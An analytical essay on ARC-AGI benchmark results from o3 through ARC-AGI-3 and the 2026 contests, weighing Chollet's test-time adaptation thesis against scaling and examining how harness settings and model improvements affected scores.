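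When o1 came out, Lambert had himself believed that it used search at test time, but he thought people had misread o3's cost, which covered 1,024 separate chains of ordinary length. This removes one reason to think o3 used search, though it doesn't prove that it didn't, and OpenAI has never published the details. Still, OpenAI's staff knew how the model worked and Chollet was guessing, so their account is more likely to be right.

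His other guess, that o3 relied on chains of thought written and labelled by human experts, looked doubtful from the start. When OpenAI released o1, an OpenAI researcher said that reinforcement learning on the model's own chains worked better than having people write them. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed this publicly in January 2025 when it released R1, a reasoning model trained partly on labelled examples of reasoning, and R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone.

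ARC Prize tested DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1 on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where they scored 14% and 15.8%. On AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, DeepSeek reported 71% for R1-Zero and 76% for R1, up from about 40% for the model both started from. ARC Prize concluded that human labelling is unnecessary where answers are easy to check, though it may still be necessary for reasoning across many subjects. R1-Zero also weakened the contrast Chollet had drawn with AlphaZero. However, R1-Zero started from a network pretrained on human writing, whereas AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game.

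ARC Prize still listed o3 as using search, without giving new evidence, but it now listed o1 as using none. Chollet had credited the whole o series with the ability to recombine knowledge into new programs. If o1 could do this without search, then the ability did not depend on search.

Most of Chollet's diagnosis holds even if both guesses were wrong. A model that proposes a rule in a single chain of thought, rejects it because it fails on the second demonstration, and tries another is adapting to the puzzle, even without a search tree. GPT-4.5's low score also doesn't depend on how o3 worked. But if McAleese and Lambert are right, another claim he made to Patel fails. He said that LLMs are "intrinsically limited" because each is "a big parametric curve", and that going further would take "a different type of model" with program search as its outer structure. On their account, o3 was still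 a big parametric curve, and its only outer structure was a vote.

The slogan about architecture has the same problem. Lambert thought the simplest explanation for such quick progress was that o3 had o1's architecture and training method, scaled up. Chollet may have meant "architecture" more loosely, to include how developers train a model and how it works at test time. He can defend the slogan that way, but then his category becomes very broad. GPT-4o had also reasoned step by step in Greenblatt's system. If any useful chain of thought counts as program search, the older models were doing some of it badly, and reinforcement learning made them much better at it.

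### Which kind of scale?

Both sides could cite o3 as support because "scale" can mean the size of the pretraining run, the amount of reinforcement learning after it, or the computing used on each problem.

The evidence on pretraining favours Chollet, because even GPT-4.5 barely raised the score. Scaling proponents can reply that pretraining is a foundation and shouldn't be judged by what it achieves alone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in a video released the day o3 was announced that the reason to make models bigger was that they "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of them". (RLHF is an older form of reinforcement learning, based on people's ratings of a model's answers.) Lambert suspected that o3 used a base model two to five times larger than o1's, although he inferred this from estimated prices and OpenAI never confirmed it. Amodei's argument is plausible for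 a general-purpose model but less convincing for ARC puzzles, which require very little stored knowledge.

The results on reinforcement learning are better for the scaling proponents. R1-Zero is the purest case of a model that learned to reason by reward, and its 14% only equalled the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary LLM. If this training had given LLMs an ability they completely lacked, R1-Zero should have scored well above Sonnet. o1 scored higher, and o3, with still more reinforcement learning, scored much higher again. This looks like an improvement that grows with the amount of training. The comparison is rough, because o3 had also practised on ARC puzzles and wrote far more text for each one. Chollet could rightly add that somebody had to have the new idea before anyone could scale it, but he had expected the idea to be much harder to find.

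Both sides can claim the gains from computing at test time as support. ARC Prize ran o1 at three levels of effort. It scored 20.5% with about 7,000 tokens per puzzle, 31% with 13,000 and 35% with 22,000, so tripling the tokens added 14.5 points. Chollet would call this adaptation, while a scaling proponent would call it another case of scores rising with compute. ARC Prize had compared o1's curve to Greenblatt's, which gained about three points each time he doubled the number of programs. o3 gained only about 1.6 points per doubling when OpenAI went from 6 attempts to 1,024. It had less room to improve because it was closer to the maximum score, but it also had no equivalent of Greenblatt's check on the demonstrations, which can pick out one correct program among thousands of bad ones. Extra attempts help more when there is a reliable way to recognise a right answer, and Chollet had named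 the lack of one as a weakness of o3.

Even the best-known case for scale, Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, is compatible with Chollet's approach. Sutton, a reinforcement learning pioneer, argued that methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Lambert thought the essay fitted his account of o1 as one model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. But Sutton named both learning and search as ways to use the extra computing power, and Chollet had been recommending search all along.

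## Have later results favoured test-time adaptation or scale?

o3's scores left the effects of better training and of more computing at test time tangled together. Results from 2025 and 2026 separate them better, because testers ran one model under different conditions and successive models under roughly the same ones. Adaptation turned out to be indispensable, but most of the later improvement came from better models, not from the machinery Chollet wanted to build around them.

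Much of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games that ARC Prize launched in March 2026. At each step the player gets a 64×64 grid in 16 colours and a set of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody tells the player which shapes are objects, what the actions do or what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions taken with the number people needed on their first try, so a system that wins by trying everything scores poorly. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. That baseline covers only people who finished the level, so a typical player scores well below 100%, and OpenAI estimates the average at 48%.

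### The same model with a better memory

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes these low scores to the official harness, the software that controls what a model sees and keeps. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but once the record passed 175,000 characters the harness began deleting the oldest entries. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each turn.

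OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the reasoning from move to move, and the other, compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text as before.

ARC Prize later adopted a second official harness with both features, the Provider Adapter. It kept a Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In September, as ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it ran a newer OpenAI model on the semi-private games with both:

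| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, the better memory added 36 points and cut the cost by a third. In the bottom row, with reasoning set to "none", Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to preserve, but the adapter added more than 60 points. Most of that gain probably came from a fuller record of the game. Once Astra had that record, thinking longer before each move made little difference.

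Working out an unfamiliar game is test-time adaptation in Chollet's sense. But the adapter only stops the software from discarding what the model has worked out. It doesn't search, retrain the model or build a library of programs, so Astra must already have had most of the ability to adapt. The Standard harness hid part of that ability.

Zeng and colleagues built a harness, Schema, that is much closer to Chollet's own proposal. The model writes the rules of a game as an executable program, tests the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and revises the program when a prediction fails. It uses the program to plan its moves. Schema did not change the models' weights, and it reached 95.35% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol and 99% with two of Anthropic's Claude models.

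Those figures somewhat overstate Schema's performance. When a game scored below 80, the team reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher result. The team also reported results only for public games, and designers can fit a harness to games they have seen. The Decoder reported that in an earlier test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

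Chollet responded to OpenAI's complaint by ruling out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He said general settings that every customer can use are fair, provided testers report them and their cost. Schema is good evidence that program synthesis works on these games, but it probably counts as custom-made because people supplied the strategy of writing and testing programs.

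Astra needed less of that help. In another harness, which let it run code, it played a maze game with guards. It first wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat and another for moving guards, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what it saw. Even in the Standard harness, without code, it invented a shorthand for its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two mechanisms. This looks a lot like building new programs, which Chollet had said LLMs could not do, and the model started doing it without a program search around it.

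### Better models in the same harness

Without the Provider Adapter, verified scores for leading models on the semi-private games started at 0.51% in March. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% in July. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 soon raised the record to 30.2%, and Astra reached 62.7% in September. Faisal (2026) writes in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the contest results, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% with the Standard harness by December.

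The test conditions were not the same throughout. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that from 14 April the human baseline changed from the second-best player to the median player, and the maximum credit for a level rose. If the second-best player finished a level in 20 actions and the median player in 35, a model that took 35 now matches the baseline. Both changes raise scores, though they do little for a model that can barely finish a level. The harness may have changed too. In ARC Prize's September description, the model keeps its notes through a whole game, whereas the July version deleted old entries, so some of Astra's lead over Sol may come from better notes.

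Comparing the two models with their memory intact avoids that difficulty. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra 98.6%. Sol played the public games and Astra the semi-private ones, which ARC Prize expects to be easier by up to 15 points. Adding 15 points to Sol's score still leaves Astra ahead by about 45. Astra with the poorer memory also beat Sol with the better one. So between July and September, changing the model raised the score more than changing OpenAI's two settings did.

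That result favours better models, but not necessarily pretraining scale. OpenAI could have enlarged the pretraining run, extended the reinforcement learning or improved its methods for either, and the scores are consistent with any of these.

The most direct test of pretraining would be to run a series of ever larger models on ARC-AGI-1 and -2 with reasoning switched off. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* has a category, "Base LLMs", for models that answer in a single pass, such as GPT-4.5, which scored 10% on ARC-AGI-1. Astra's scores with reasoning set to "none" don't isolate the effect of pretraining, because a game gives the model new information after every move, so the model can adapt without a long chain of thought. OpenAI also trains its models to reason, and that training presumably still affects them when reasoning is off. Chollet's claim that pretraining scale alone does not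 produce fluid intelligence has therefore survived, partly because leading developers now train their best models to reason and seldom test the claim.

On the static puzzles, better models can quickly replace elaborate adaptation. In late 2025 the company Poetiq wrapped Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a harness that generated, checked and revised solutions. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that this raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, and its cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. Less than a year later, a Chinese model did better without a harness. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at 4 cents a puzzle, and 89% on ARC-AGI-1 at 2 cents. The o3 preview had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $4,560 a puzzle.

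The DeepSeek model still did better with more time to think, gaining 5 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 15 on ARC-AGI-2 when its reasoning effort went from low to maximum. Adaptation therefore helped more on the harder puzzles, as Chollet would expect, but by then it was cheap and built into the model.

### The open contests

The ARC-AGI-2 contest gives cleaner evidence in one respect, because entries run offline on a fully private set. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* gives the target as 85% within the computing limits of Kaggle, the website that hosts the contest. The 2025 winner, NVARC, scored 24% by combining test-time training with many artificial puzzles. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's win the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

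Faisal credits the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which doesn't show how much of the 67-point rise came from adaptation and how much from stronger open models or more practice puzzles. In January, Chollet and his colleagues thought contestants needed only engineering to reach 85% accuracy, but that closing the efficiency gap would take "fundamental science and new ideas". That judgment is now out of date, because four teams reached 85% within the efficiency limits in under a year.

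Systems with no pretraining better isolate the effect of adaptation. Liao and Gu's CompressARC, which won a 2025 paper prize, starts with 76,000 random numbers and trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes. It looks for the shortest description that reproduces the puzzle. In the dripping example, "colours fill downwards" is much shorter than a list of every cell, and it also determines the missing grid. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

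Others have taken this further. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on the training puzzles and the test puzzles' demonstrations together. The run took an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card, and the network scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in the 2026 contest.

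None of these networks was trained on internet text, so their scores can't come from templates learned there. The 76-million-parameter model did far better on ARC-AGI-2 than the released o3, which scored under 3%. A good learning method can evidently replace a lot of scale on these puzzles, though the best of these small systems still scores more than 50 points below Chen's.

Some evidence also supports the hybrid of neural networks and explicit programs that Chollet has long recommended. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program search that uses no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with NVARC's 2025 system, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The two methods evidently solve different puzzles, but the gain is small compared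 with the year's overall progress.

### Are reasoning models limited by what they know?

By January 2026 Chollet and his colleagues had a new account of reasoning models' limits. *ARC Prize 2025* describes these models' performance as "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage". According to the report, they can reliably automate a kind of task if their pretraining data covers it well and a computer can check the answers. The report compares the invention of chain-of-thought reasoning to that of the transformer, the network design behind LLMs. It also accepts that models can adapt to tasks "somewhat removed" from what they know, though not to tasks far from it, whereas in 2024 Chollet had said that LLMs could not adapt to the slightest novelty.

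Chollet's team at ARC Prize gives models the puzzles as grids of digits, without mentioning ARC or colours. Gemini 3 Deep Think still wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, the colours ARC uses, so it had clearly been trained on ARC puzzles. In its report, the team argues that the private puzzles are similar enough to the public ones for this familiarity to help, but it could not say by how much.

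Early results on ARC-AGI-3, which used a new format, fitted the claim. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models sometimes mistook a new game for one from their training data.

Astra's results fit much less well. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games, and it acknowledged that this was wrong. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence divides by experience, which within a game means the actions taken, so Astra beats most people on that part of his measure. Chollet can still reply that Astra's training gave it far more experience than any person gets in a lifetime.

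He could also say that coverage had improved. The public games had been online for months, and developers could have trained on them or on imitations. But if success is the only evidence of good coverage, the claim can explain any result. Patel made the same complaint about memorised templates in 2024. A better test uses material that appeared after the model's training data was collected. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after Sol's knowledge cutoff. This isn't decisive either, because the game is a sequel and Sol's training data may have covered the original well.

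Mathematics fits the coverage claim better. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's organisers cited two proofs from 2026, OpenAI's proof on the forced Navier–Stokes equations and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he produced with Claude. Models are trained on a great deal of mathematics, and a computer can check a formal proof, so mathematics meets both of the January conditions. The same report, however, dismissed machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" as science fiction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis need not be a paradigm shift, but within the year that dismissal looked much harder to defend.

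### Moving the goalposts

ARC Prize called Astra's results a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but said that Astra was not AGI. It thanked Chollet in the post for an early review, so he presumably accepted that judgment. A sceptic would see a familiar pattern of testers announcing a harder test after a model passes the current one.

Chollet has a good answer to the crude version of that charge. His December 2024 criterion was that AGI arrives only when nobody can make tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so applying it requires making new tests. ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 in the same post that reported o3's score. It also says it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

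He and his organisation have also said things that are harder to reconcile with this. In June 2024 he said "quite possibly" about whether a score of 80% would put the field on track for AGI. In April 2026 ARC Prize presented results from 458 people in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* and wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Five months later Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency, and ARC Prize still held that AGI had not been reached.

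No single score can satisfy the criterion, since somebody might always think of another task, but one can measure how long each set of tasks lasts. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years and ARC-AGI-2 less than two. ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months if one accepts the Provider Adapter, which Chollet's own rule about general settings allows.

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal says it will target the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. In September ARC Prize was also considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems. Most people cannot improve AI systems, and few can produce an original idea on request. If ordinary people also find ARC-AGI-4 hard, a low AI score will not be evidence against AGI by Chollet's criterion. If his team can only find tasks that AI fails by choosing ones that most people fail too,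 the criterion is close to being met. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize recruited members of the public without regard to their skill at puzzles, and ARC-AGI-4 will need to pass the same check.
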